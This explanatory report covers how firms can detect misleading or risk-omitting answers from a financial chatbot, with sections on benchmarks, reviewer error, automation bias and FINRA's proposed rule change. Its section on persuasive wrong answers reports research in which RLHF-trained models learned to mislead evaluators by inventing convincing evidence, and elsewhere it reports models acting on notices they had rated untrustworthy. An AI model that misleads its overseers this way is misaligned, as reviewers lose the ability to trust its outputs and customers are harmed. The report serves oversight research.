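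A debate cannot recover a fact that the search missed. If the search returns only the page of the fund's report that highlights its three good years, the scientist can object that three years are few, but cannot point to the 12% loss. *RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public messages, similarly found that models given only a claim and brief context could often infer how readers would interpret a message, but were much less reliable at identifying how it misled them, particularly when the cause was an omission. The study recommends using such models for preliminary analysis and for directing a search for evidence.

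### Comparing a short text with the full one

News previews, the headlines and pictures that people see on social media, provide a cleaner test because the full article shows what the preview left out. One preview in *What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests a coordinated crackdown on illegal actors, while the article stresses public concern that the operations were hurting ordinary immigrants.

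Li and colleagues built MM-Misleading, a benchmark of 6,000 article previews, half of them misleading. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 separately described what a reader would conclude from each preview alone, then from the whole article. Each model labelled the preview misleading if the difference substantially changed the apparent nature or implications of the event. The researchers kept only the previews on which the models agreed. Three people who checked the test set agreed with more than 94% of the labels.

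Li and colleagues then trained OMGuard, a small model based on Qwen3-VL-8B, to compare the two impressions and explain its verdict. The table shows how it and other models did on 1,000 previews. The last column applies their error rates to a chatbot that misleads in 0.5% of its replies.

| Model | Misleading previews caught | Acceptable previews passed | Precision at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 95% | 4% |
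| Qwen3-VL-8B with step-by-step reasoning | 71% | 68% | 1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B trained on labels only | 75% | 93% | 5% |
| OMGuard | 88% | 84% | 3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 96% | 9% |

OMGuard and the far larger Qwen3-VL-235B were both right about 86% of the time, but they would create very different workloads for reviewers. If 5,000 of a million replies were misleading, OMGuard would catch 4,400 of them and wrongly flag about 159,000 others. The larger model would catch 3,800 and wrongly flag about 40,000. Step-by-step reasoning also led to more false flags, because the model began to treat harmless differences between preview and article as misleading.

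The scores are probably too high for borderline omissions, because the benchmark, like FinGuard-Bench, leaves out disputed cases.

The most transferable finding is that missing background or conditions accounted for 67% of the misleading previews. These previews usually kept the article's topic but left out a fact that changed its meaning. The best-years answer is similar, since it is on the right subject but omits most of the record. A broker could adapt the method by asking a model what a customer would expect after reading the chatbot's answer, and what the same customer would expect after seeing all ten years of returns.

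The explanation is also useful for fixing the text. OMGuard corrected 75% of misleading headlines when it had to detect the problem, explain it and rewrite the headline. When Li and colleagues told models that a headline was misleading but not why, the success rate was 17%. A compliance system that only flags text would leave a reviewer, or the chatbot, to work out what was missing.

### Omissions in honest and dishonest news

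*Reasoning About the Unsaid* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents OmiGraph, a system that looks for missing facts in other coverage when a text has no full version to compare with. OmiGraph finds articles on similar topics from the previous three days. A language model compares their sentences with those in the target article and suggests what the target left out and why, for example "to downplay the political motivations behind actions". OmiGraph links the sentences in a graph, a network whose connections carry these suggested reasons, and uses it to decide whether the article is misinformation.

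Adding OmiGraph to BERT, an older text classifier, raised its macro F1 from 71% to 75% on English posts and from 79% to 84% on Chinese ones. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) extends the idea by having a model write out the missing fact.

Wang and colleagues also had a language model sort the omissions that OmiGraph found into eight types. The bond-fund examples are invented.

| Type of omission | What the text leaves out | Example for the bond fund |
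|---|---|---|
| Contextual | Background | Interest rates were falling in the three good years |
| Complexity | Complications | The fund's price depends on interest rates as well as on borrowers repaying |
| Comparative | Figures for comparison | The other seven years' returns |
| Impact | Possible consequences | A 12% loss on $10,000 is $1,200 |
| Accountability | Who is responsible | Nobody guarantees the return |
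| Severity | The seriousness of a risk | The answer calls a 12% loss "a softer year" |
| Stakeholder | Other people's views | Independent analysts rate the fund poorly |
| Political context | Political motives | No obvious equivalent |

Misinformation had more comparative and stakeholder omissions than real news. Real news more often left out complications, presumably because journalists have to simplify. Misinformation less often played down severity or responsibility, since many false stories depend on blame and alarm. A broker can expect the opposite for severity, because an answer that helps to sell a fund would play down its risks.

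OmiGraph's gains show that looking for omissions helps to identify misinformation. The benchmark labels whole posts as real or fake and does not list what each post left out, so the gains do not measure how many omissions OmiGraph finds. The method also depends on other texts containing the missing fact. If every available page about a bond fund is marketing that highlights the same three good years, comparing those pages will not reveal the loss.

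### Are risks stated beside benefits?

Most of this research uses news and politics. Medicine has a closer equivalent to the bond fund, because an answer about a drug should give both its uses and its contraindications, the conditions that make it dangerous to take. In *LABEL*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) sampled three approved uses and three contraindications for each of 574 drugs, then searched for them in Wikipedia articles and research abstracts. These texts mentioned 29% of the uses but 16% of the contraindications. Official drug labels mentioned both equally often.

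Language models had the same gap. From the smallest to the largest of five Qwen2.5 models, accuracy rose by 18 percentage points on approved uses but by only 5 on contraindications. But when a passage stated the contraindication, models used it as well as they used a stated benefit. Directing safety questions to the official labels raised accuracy by 16 points when the label contained the answer.

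These models are old, and Rayeed and colleagues tested models' knowledge rather than their ability to detect an omitted risk. The result still matters for an LLM judge, because a judge that relies on memory may miss an absent warning if its training texts left out the same warning. A broker should therefore give the judge the fund's full record of returns and the risk section of its prospectus, as well as the passages that support the answer.

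Other medical work directly examines omissions in chatbots' answers. *MIRA* (2026) tests whether fluent answers leave out or weaken key facts when a question's wording suggests that the user knows little about health. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) found that omissions in answers about mental health were more likely when users wrote long, realistic messages or expressed great distress. A firm that tests its chatbot with short, tidy questions may therefore underestimate how often it leaves out a risk. A message such as "I've just lost my job and need somewhere safe for my savings" would be a better test than "Is this fund safe?"

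A judge also has to decide which omissions matter. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), which compares LLM judges with clinicians, grades medical answers on a five-point scale by the harm their omissions could cause. An answer that omits a life-threatening contraindication gets 1, while one that anticipates the patient's likely mistakes gets 5. On a similar scale for funds, omitting the 12% loss would lower the score far more than omitting the fund's launch date.

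In finance, *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025) introduces CNFinBench, which includes a rubric for grading answers to investors who hold mistaken beliefs. An answer loses two points if it doesn't mention any risks, assumptions or limits unprompted, and five if it uses one-sided reasoning to support an investment. The best-years answer would lose points for both. However, CNFinBench grades chatbots, and no public benchmark appears to measure how often a detector flags a financial answer for leaving out a material risk.

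### How stable are the labels?

How far people agree on which texts mislead varies widely between studies, partly because the studies ask them to draw different distinctions.

In *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote short narratives about finance, health, elections and other subjects, and another model kept those that seemed credible and worth sharing. Two people then labelled 150 of them as true, false, unverifiable or misleading. On the 60 narratives both labelled, their agreement was little better than chance (Cohen's kappa = 0.151). All their disagreements were about whether a narrative was true or unverifiable, and they agreed completely on which ones were problematic.

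The low kappa therefore shows that the line between true and unverifiable is unstable, but it is weak evidence about the label "misleading". The eight misleading narratives were also unusually easy to recognise, because each contained a made-up statistic. The unstable line still matters to a broker because a checking system may count unverifiable claims as errors, as FinGround does when it checks answers about company filings. If one reviewer accepts "analysts expect steady returns" as true and another calls it unverifiable, the firm's measured error rate will then depend on who labels the claims.

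People disagree about misleading omissions too. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked people to identify several kinds of empty or deceptive language in chatbots' answers, including paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. One example is a chatbot that praises a fund's strong past returns but omits its high risks. Agreement across the categories, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.03 and 0.18. An LLM judge matched the majority's label 70% to 90% of the time. It matched every time when at least 80% of the people agreed, so all its mismatches were in the more disputed cases, where a firm most needs help.

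Trained compliance reviewers might agree more often than these participants, but agreement was also low in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024), where kappa was about 0.2 when people judged whether a report had changed a causal claim or generalised a finding. Language models also disagree with one another. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) gave four models the same instructions for identifying deceptive replies. The study's main judge had a kappa of 0.63 with Claude Sonnet 5 but only 0.39 with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

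A more detailed definition can change the label as well as the level of agreement. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) gives a short and a long definition of bias by omission. Both cover facts a reasonable reader would need to interpret the main claim fairly, but the long one explicitly adds how the data were collected. Suppose the chatbot quotes all ten years of returns without mentioning that they exclude fees. A reviewer with the short definition might pass the answer, but one with the long definition would have a clear reason to flag it.

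The high agreement on MM-Misleading is consistent with these results because the benchmark had already excluded previews on which two models disagreed. A broker can improve agreement more honestly by writing a definition with examples from its own products.

### The same advice for different readers

Even a complete and balanced answer can be wrong for a particular customer. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tested how much a grader's knowledge of the user changes the grade. They wrote common questions about health and personal finance, such as how to manage debt or buy a home, and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in each field created profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user might have a low income, heavy debt and little support from family.

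OpenAI's o3 then graded the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for the user in the profile. Without a profile, it generally rated the answers 5, or "safe". The same answers dropped to 3, or "somewhat unsafe", when the profile described a highly vulnerable user. This drop occurred in both fields and for all three chatbots. Grades stayed the same or rose slightly for users with low vulnerability. For those with medium vulnerability, they fell by about a point on health questions and hardly changed on financial ones.

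Kempermann and colleagues tested whether the problem disappears when users explain their situation, by adding one, three or five personal facts to each question. To choose the facts, they asked professionals which ones mattered most and regular chatbot users which ones they would mention. The two groups largely chose the same facts. With five facts in the question, the answers for highly vulnerable users improved from 3 to almost 4, but the grade was still about a point lower when o3 had the full profile.

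The main weakness is that nobody compared o3's grades with those of financial advisers or doctors. The judge may have lowered its grades because a profile described someone as poor and isolated, whether or not the advice would harm that person. A judge's instructions can produce this effect. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), which examines real conversations in four countries, uses a prompt that lets the judge lower a grade by one point for highly vulnerable users and raise it by one point for those with strong resources. Two identical answers could therefore receive grades two points apart because of the scoring rule alone.

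The direction of the effect in Kempermann and colleagues' study is easier to believe than its size. Advice to put savings in an investment fund is riskier for someone who cannot afford a loss, and a grader who doesn't know who the advice is for has to assume an average reader.

### Why the reply alone cannot settle the saver's case

Suppose the broker's chatbot sends the same recommendation of an investment fund to 1,000 customers, and 50 of them need the money within three months. A classifier that reads only the reply receives 1,000 identical texts, so it either flags them all, catching the 50 unsuitable recommendations but raising 950 false alarms, or flags none and misses all 50. Flagging a random tenth would catch about 5 unsuitable recommendations and wrongly flag about 95 others.

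In every case, the classifier flags the same share of suitable and unsuitable recommendations, so the firm can't identify the affected customers or estimate how many there are, even with the Rogan–Gladen correction. A better model or an expert reviewer would not help, because the reply contains no information about the deadline. Small differences in wording between replies would not change this unless they reflected something the customer had written.

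If 20 of the 50 customers mention a house deposit in their messages, a perfect reviewer who reads the full conversations can identify only those 20, a sensitivity of 40%, because the other 30 conversations look just like those of the 950 customers who can wait.

A chatbot may also ignore a deadline that the customer mentions. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that investment advice from language models mostly followed the risk tolerance that clients reported. The models gave too little weight to age, income, when clients would need the money and how easily they could withdraw it. A chatbot could therefore recommend shares to someone who is happy to take risks but needs the money for a deposit in three months. Letting the models search the web reduced the problem but did not remove it. A monitoring system should check conversations that mention a deadline, even if the recommendation matches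 the customer's stated risk tolerance.

When the customer reveals nothing, the advice may reflect the model's own default. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that GPT tended to answer as a moderately aggressive investor and varied the most, while Llama was more cautious and Gemini took moderate risks very consistently. A broker that switched model suppliers could therefore change the risk in its advice without editing its instructions, and checking each reply separately might reveal nothing wrong.

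### Checklists, reference answers and customer profiles

A checklist rule can catch some omissions, for example by requiring any answer that quotes past returns to include the worst year. An ordinary program could also compare the average of the quoted returns (7%) with the fund's ten-year average (2.1%) and hold the answer for review because the gap is so large.

Both checks miss answers that avoid figures, such as "the fund has had several excellent years". A chatbot can also satisfy a checklist while playing down the risk, for instance by mentioning the 12% loss in the last line of a long, enthusiastic reply. General categories may help a little with omissions that the checklist's author did not foresee. Wang and colleagues had a model generate possible missing facts without consulting other articles, and giving it their eight types of omission raised OmiGraph's macro F1 from 73.4% to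 74.2%.

Another option is to have an expert write a fair answer to each common question and let a judge compare the chatbot's reply with it. The judge then doesn't have to decide for itself what a fair account contains. But there are many fair ways to describe a fund, and a judge may flag a good reply because it differs from the reference answer. If the expert forgot to mention that the price falls when interest rates rise, the judge may also pass replies that omit this. The reference answer needs updating after every bad year, and it is still written for an average customer.

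Supplying the customer's profile deals with that last problem. *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisers, uses a judge to grade how well advice fits the client's risk profile, holdings, cash and goals, and penalises generic advice. A broker has some of this information about account holders but may have none about visitors to its website. An account holder's file can also be out of date, as when a form completed two years ago lists retirement as the goal of a customer who is now buying a house.

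A firm might also ask the chatbot to assess its own information before acting. Kanaan and colleagues found this safeguard unreliable. They gave five models false notices that asked for payments, passwords or changes of plan, and had the models rate each notice's credibility before using simulated tools. The models carried out 27% to 99% of the harmful requests in notices they had rated untrustworthy. Asking for the rating helped somewhat, since harmful actions rose by an average of 15 percentage points without it. The experiment tested tool use rather than customer advice, but it is a good reason to have separate software hold a flagged reply instead of trusting the chatbot to withhold it.

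For the saver, the easiest remedy is to have the chatbot ask when the customer will need the money before it recommends anything. The study of mental-health answers similarly recommends clarifying questions when important details are missing. The customer's reply puts the deadline in the log, where a simple rule can block the chatbot from recommending an investment fund to anyone who needs the money within, for example, three years. The rule still fails if the customer answers "not for a while" but finds a house the following week and needs the money sooner than expected.

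## Experiments with human reviewers

Asking customers when they need their money answers one question, but reviewers still have to judge many others. They label the replies that a firm uses to measure its classifier, and they decide which of the classifier's flags are right. If the reviewers are often wrong, both the measurement and the final decision are wrong too.

### Persuasive wrong answers

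Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. People can rate a wrong answer highly if it looks right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes answers more accurate or only more convincing.

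Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers and editors, saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to choose the correct answer. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, more than most people can read in that time. In a second task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct judgments.

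| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted approval by earlier evaluators | 41% | 65% |
| Questions | Predicted votes from Chatbot Arena users | 47% | 70% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 30% | 48% |

The training barely made the models more accurate. In the experiment in the first row, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 43% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers, invented more convincing evidence, and picked out parts of the passage that seemed to support those answers. The bond-fund chatbot's best-years answer is persuasive for much the same reason.

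These models were small and are long outdated, so the acceptance rates are no guide to current chatbots. But rewarding apparent correctness may well still cause models to mislead people. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, their model misled people far less often. A broker that fine-tunes its chatbot on replies its reviewers approved could therefore teach it to write replies that those reviewers wrongly approve.

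Letting people do their own research doesn't necessarily help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave participants long answers from GPT-4, told them the model was usually but not always right, and let them check its claims online. After their research, the participants were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. A reanalysis of data from an earlier, more optimistic study suggested that people had done well there partly because they knew things the model did not. By that reasoning, a broker's reviewer is more useful checking a reply against the fund's own documents than searching the web for something that agrees with it.

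A result from medicine is more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that clinicians' corrections cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But clinicians can check a dictated note against their memory of what it was meant to contain, which a compliance reviewer reading a stranger's conversation with a chatbot cannot do. The review also found that omissions may be especially hard to spot.

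### When a machine has already judged the text

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. It can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong flag or to miss a fault the machine did not flag.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that gives the clearest figures. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

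This drop partly reflects the help people got from correct suggestions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a separate study of 223 health professionals, who were still less accurate with wrong advice than with no advice. The article also reports that people defer more when a machine's output is harder to check. A classifier's verdict will therefore probably sway a reviewer more about whether an answer is balanced than about whether it states the right fee, which is easy to look up.

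Trained staff may resist automation bias better than the volunteers in many of these experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that the studies reporting no automation bias had all used experts on tasks that resembled their work, while those reporting it had often used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. Expertise doesn't fully protect reviewers, though, since the readers in the mammogram experiment were specialists rating the kind of image they specialise in.

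The closest experiment to compliance work used laypeople. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 American adults to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Participants who had to correct every figure they rejected accepted more wrong figures than those who could reject a figure without correcting it. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age or other demographic traits, and sceptics caught more errors than enthusiasts.

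Firms often make rejecting a reply more work than approving it. If a reviewer can approve a reply with one click but must write a note and draft a correction to reject it, Beck and colleagues' result suggests that reviewers will approve more misleading replies. Compliance staff have professional reasons to reject these replies despite the extra work, but they also have a queue of replies to clear.

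A missing flag can influence a reviewer too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that in aviation and monitoring tasks, people have overlooked problems that an automated system failed to flag. The same could happen when a firm has reviewers check a sample of unflagged replies to estimate how many misleading ones its classifier missed. Suppose the classifier missed 750, and reviewers would recognise 80% of them without knowing its verdict but only 50% if they knew it had passed the reply. The firm would estimate about 600 misses from the first group's sample and about 375 from the second's. The second group's trust in the classifier would lead the firm to overestimate how well it works.

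### When faults are rare

Reviewers also miss more faults when faults are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* summarises laboratory searches for a visual target, in which participants missed 7% of targets when a target appeared 50% of the time, 16% when one appeared 10% of the time, and 30% when one appeared 1% of the time.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, showed that specialists at work also miss more targets when targets are rare. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 breast radiologists at an American hospital, which raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session, knowing it was a study, and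 missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work.

The two readings differed in setting as well as in the share of cancers, since one took place in the clinic and the other in a laboratory. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the results, because the radiologists had more reason to be careful with what they took to be real patients. They think people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner and become less willing to call a doubtful case positive. The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic (20% against 27%), although that difference could be due to chance.

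Reading a chatbot's reply differs from searching an image, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with compliance staff. But if only 0.5% of replies are misleading, the conditions are similar, and a test in which half the replies are misleading would make reviewers look more reliable than they are in their daily work.

A classifier partly solves this problem because misleading replies are more common among those it flags. At the error rates assumed earlier, about one in 13 flagged replies is misleading. Reviewers who sample unflagged replies have the hardest job, because misleading replies are rarest in that group and the classifier has already passed all of them.

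### How far experts agree

No published experiment appears to measure how often trained compliance reviewers agree that a financial text is misleading. The three experts who labelled FinGuard's test answers initially agreed on 86.9% of them, but they judged whether an answer helped someone break a rule.

In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people independently judged 60 test cases from an application built on a language model. They agreed on 83% of the cases, but their Cohen's kappa was only 0.36. An LLM judge had a kappa of 0.44 with one evaluator and 0.15 with the other. A firm that validated its judge against a single reviewer could therefore get a respectable or a poor score, depending on the reviewer.

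Experts can disagree because they apply different standards, or because each notices faults that the other overlooks. Academic peer review provides evidence of the second cause. *PRISM* (2026) pooled the flaws that human and AI reviewers found in research papers. Individual human reviews contained only 31% of the critical flaws in that pool, while the best AI reviewer found 64%. If two compliance reviewers disagree because one didn't notice that the worst year was missing, a second reader might help, but a better definition of "balanced" won't. The firm needs a better definition if both reviewers noticed the omission and only one thought it mattered.

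### The FCA's research on model-written guidance

In May 2025, the FCA published two pilot studies of text language models wrote for consumers. For *Money Talks* (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025), FCA staff first used three kinds of prompt to have GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write simple definitions and examples of 241 financial terms.

Two FCA staff with relevant expertise scored nearly every definition from 1 to 5 on accuracy, absence of misinformation, absence of jargon, and how well the example worked. Accuracy and misinformation had separate scales to distinguish definitions that left out something important from those that contained something false. In five of the six combinations of model and prompt, high scores were more common for absence of misinformation than for accuracy, with the widest gap being 96% against 82%. Common faults included incomplete definitions and missing financial context.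 Some examples also presented an occasional event as inevitable, such as a lender seizing the car whenever a borrower defaults on a car loan.

The scores were good overall, although several markers said that scoring consistently was difficult and quite subjective, even for definitions this simple.

The automated evaluation used two older kinds of measure. A readability formula from 1948 used sentence length and the number of difficult words, and a similarity score compared the meaning of each definition with that of a human-written one. Neither was meaningfully related to the markers' total scores. Similarity rose slightly with the accuracy score, but this may be because the markers had also seen the human-written definitions.

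Ahmed and colleagues then looked at 49 cases in which the markers and the automated scores clearly disagreed. In 21, markers gave high scores to AI-generated definitions that were harder to read than the human-written ones. Some of these AI-generated definitions used jargon to explain jargon. In 15, markers liked a definition with a low similarity score, often because the model had explained the term well in a different way. In the other 13, markers gave low scores despite good automated ones, complaining of childish or unrealistic examples and of oversimplification. One model had explained compound interest with replanted "money fruit", although compound interest does not grow the way crops do.

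The FCA researchers concluded that a firm needs both kinds of evaluation because they measure different things. Experts can tell whether a definition is technically right, but they are poor judges of whether an ordinary customer will understand it because they know the jargon. A formula may be a better guide to that. The pilot did not test LLM judges, so the conclusion may not apply to them. The researchers suggested studying them but expected some manual review to remain necessary.

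The second pilot tested the guidance on readers. The researchers asked 9,305 UK adults to imagine that they could save £200 a month, would not need the money for a year and wanted the best interest rate without investing. The participants then chose among four kinds of savings account, and the right choice was a regular saver. One group read human-written questions and answers on a web page, another used a chatbot with text from a language model, and a third had both. The chatbot was simulated and had three fixed follow-up questions, and the researchers had checked its text for accuracy and relevance beforehand.

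| Guidance | Chose the right account |
|---|---|
| Web page | 49% |
| Web page and chatbot | 48% |
| Chatbot only | 37% |

About a quarter of the chatbot-only group never opened the chatbot and saw no guidance. That explains only part of the gap, because even those who opened it and asked a follow-up question chose correctly just 40% of the time. On questions about the accounts, the group scored two percentage points below the web-page group's 85%. People offered the chatbot were still more likely to say they would use one for financial decisions in future.

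The experiment cannot show whether the wording or the presentation caused the worse choices, since both differed from the web page. A live chatbot that answered customers' own questions might also do better. Even when a firm's staff approve every sentence of some guidance, its customers can still choose the wrong account after reading it. Measuring customer satisfaction would not have revealed the problem either, so the firm has to test which accounts customers choose.

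### Planted texts and second readers

Planting known faults tests reviewers under their normal working conditions. Evans and colleagues proposed their method as a routine audit for radiology. A broker could copy it by putting altered versions of old conversations into the reviewers' queue, where no customer would see them. Adding 50 altered replies to 10,000 that already include 50 misleading ones would raise the share of misleading replies only to about 1%, so they would still be realistically rare.

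Fifty planted texts give only a rough estimate of the miss rate. If reviewers miss 15, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 44%. The estimate also covers only the kinds of fault that were planted, so omissions and unsuitable recommendations need their own planted examples and miss rates.

Encountering faults may also make people more careful. In a survey of 380 law students, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found that those who had encountered fabricated citations reported checking more often. But students who check more will also find more fabrications, so the survey cannot establish which caused which. Evans and colleagues mention laboratory work in which a burst of frequent targets before the main search changed how people performed. A firm could start each shift with a short batch in which half the replies are misleading, then plant misleading replies later in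 the day to see whether the effect lasts.

There is little direct evidence on double review of AI-written text. Two readers who each find 31% of the serious faults, as in the peer reviews, would together find 52% if their errors were independent. But Beck and colleagues point out that people who check the same machine suggestions make more systematic errors, and that their agreement can make the results look better than they are. The second reader should therefore not see the classifier's result or the first reader's decision.

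### Sources, explanations and justifications

A review tool can also highlight claims and link them to their sources. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on people using AI systems for tasks such as shopping and medical questions. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources or were visibly inconsistent, but explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. This is probably because sources make answers easier to check, while explanations can make them feel complete.

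Professionals respond to explanations in a similar way. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who saw a biased answer from a model often failed to improve their diagnosis or made it worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that an explanation can help when it makes checking much easier than doing the whole task. For the bond fund, a link to the prospectus line that gives the 0.63% fee should help more than a paragraph on why 0.36% is plausible.

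General warnings do little. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much they followed its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail worked better, improving error-checking in three fields. A note telling reviewers "This chatbot often leaves out the worst year" would be more useful than one saying "AI output may contain errors".

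Most of these experiments studied users who wanted to finish a task. Compliance reviewers look for faults from the start, so they may gain less from a prompt to be sceptical, but they should gain at least as much from having the evidence at hand. Highlighting can draw attention only to words in the reply, so to help either group notice omissions, the tool would have to display the fund's full record beside the reply.

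Requiring reviewers to justify their decisions is a common proposal, but it has had little direct testing. The nearest evidence comes from earlier experiments which, according to *Trusting the Tool*, found that people relied less on a machine's wrong advice when they had to decide before seeing it. A reviewer could record a verdict on the reply, then see the classifier's flag and choose whether to change the verdict. This takes longer, but the firm learns how often the classifier changes its reviewers' minds, and in which direction.

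Recchia and colleagues tested another way to make people consider the alternative. They had 192 participants discuss difficult questions with GPT-4, and half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading both arguments made participants more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong, but not overall. A broker might use this method only for replies on which reviewers disagree.

If a firm requires written reasons, it should require them for approvals as well as rejections, so that approval is not the easier choice. For example, a reviewer who has to write "mentions the 12% loss" before approving an answer about past returns has to look for the loss in the answer first.

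## Records of review systems in use

A reviewer's mistake matters most when the text gets no other check before it reaches the customer. In July 2026, FINRA's Regulatory Notice 26-14 proposed ending the requirement that a registered principal approve each retail communication before use, which would let firms skip this human check on many of their communications. The notice also contains three years of data on how often FINRA's staff found fault with the communications that brokers filed.

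### What FINRA proposes

Under FINRA's proposal, each firm would write procedures to determine which categories of retail communication need a principal's approval in advance. For the rest, the firm would need the same kind of training, surveillance and follow-up that FINRA already requires for correspondence that nobody reads in advance. The firm would also have to keep evidence that it had followed the procedures and show that evidence to FINRA on request. A firm could keep approving everything in advance if it found that cheaper or more suitable. Research reports for retail investors would still need a principal's review before use.

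According to FINRA, the current rule is hard to apply to AI-generated text, partly because the required review depends on how many people receive a message and whether it recommends or promotes anything. A firm knows both before it prints a brochure, but a chatbot may begin to recommend a fund halfway through a conversation about something else, and the firm can only count afterwards how many customers received much the same answer. The speed and volume of AI-generated text add to the difficulty. Some firms also want AI to review or approve their communications, and commenters told FINRA that this does not fit with requiring a principal to approve each one.

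The proposal would also make it less important whether a chatbot's many similar answers count as correspondence or as one retail communication, because similar review standards would apply to both. The classification would still affect whether FINRA sees the text, since brokers do not usually have to file correspondence.

FINRA lists eight factors for firms to consider when they decide how to review retail communications, and firms may add others. The right-hand column shows how the eight factors apply to the bond-fund chatbot.

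| Factor | Bond-fund chatbot |
|---|---|
| Nature and complexity of the product, and the firm's familiarity with it | An ordinary bond fund is simpler than a leveraged product |
| Qualifications and experience of whoever prepared the text | For AI, firms may consider the people who supervise, validate or review the tool |
| Whether the text recommends something or promotes the firm's products or services | The savings answer recommends a fund |
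| Whether it promotes a product of an affiliate or another third party | Another company may run the fund |
| Whether it appears tailored to a particular audience or person | Most replies respond to one customer's question |
| Performance data, rankings or comparisons | The best-years answer quotes returns |
| Medium and method of distribution | A chat window open to anybody |
| Past concerns about the firm's or its staff's communications | Earlier replies that misstated a fee |

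These factors would direct reviewers to the best-years answer and the savings answer. Reviewers would probably give the 0.36% fee less attention. A one-sentence reply about charges contains no performance data and need not recommend anything, so a firm could reasonably class it as low-risk. That would do little harm if a program compared every quoted fee with a database, but a firm without such a program might never notice the error.

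None of the eight factors concerns the accuracy of the firm's checks. A firm whose classifier misses half of all unbalanced answers could sort its communications the same way as one whose classifier misses a tenth. FINRA could still object to the weaker classifier, because a firm's procedures must be reasonably designed to ensure that communications meet FINRA's standards. But a log of completed reviews would show only that the firm had carried them out, not how many misleading answers the reviewers had approved.

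A person would still have to approve much of the advertising for funds. A principal must approve a communication before the firm files it with FINRA, and FINRA intends to keep that requirement. Firms generally have ten business days after first use to file retail communications that promote a particular fund. If the chatbot gave many customers a standard answer promoting the bond fund, a principal would therefore have to approve it, but perhaps not until two weeks after the first customer read it.

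FINRA acknowledges that the change may reduce oversight of some communications. It expects no material loss of investor protection, because the content standards would stay the same and firms would remain responsible for meeting them. That responsibility gives firms a reason to look for misleading text but does not help them find it.

### Arguments in the comment letters

Mannello, a senior advertising supervision principal at the brokerage firm Osaic, argues for the change in *Sean Mannello Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* because the current rule often requires the same review for communications with very different risks. At three minutes each, approving 1,000 harmless notices takes 50 hours that a principal could spend on recommendations, performance figures and complex products. His argument depends on the firm being able to tell which communications are harmless before anyone reads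 them.

Collins, who also supports the change in general, asks whether a firm must review every item to assign it to a risk category when a representative produces a large volume of videos or AI-generated text, or whether it may rely on a documented sampling method. Collins also asks how FINRA would decide whether the sampling was adequate, and points out that a firm may keep a copy of every communication and still review very few.

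Finding no faults in a random sample of 300 replies would suggest a fault rate below about 1%. FINRA would still have to decide whether that is low enough, and whether the same limit should apply to misstated fees and unsuitable recommendations.

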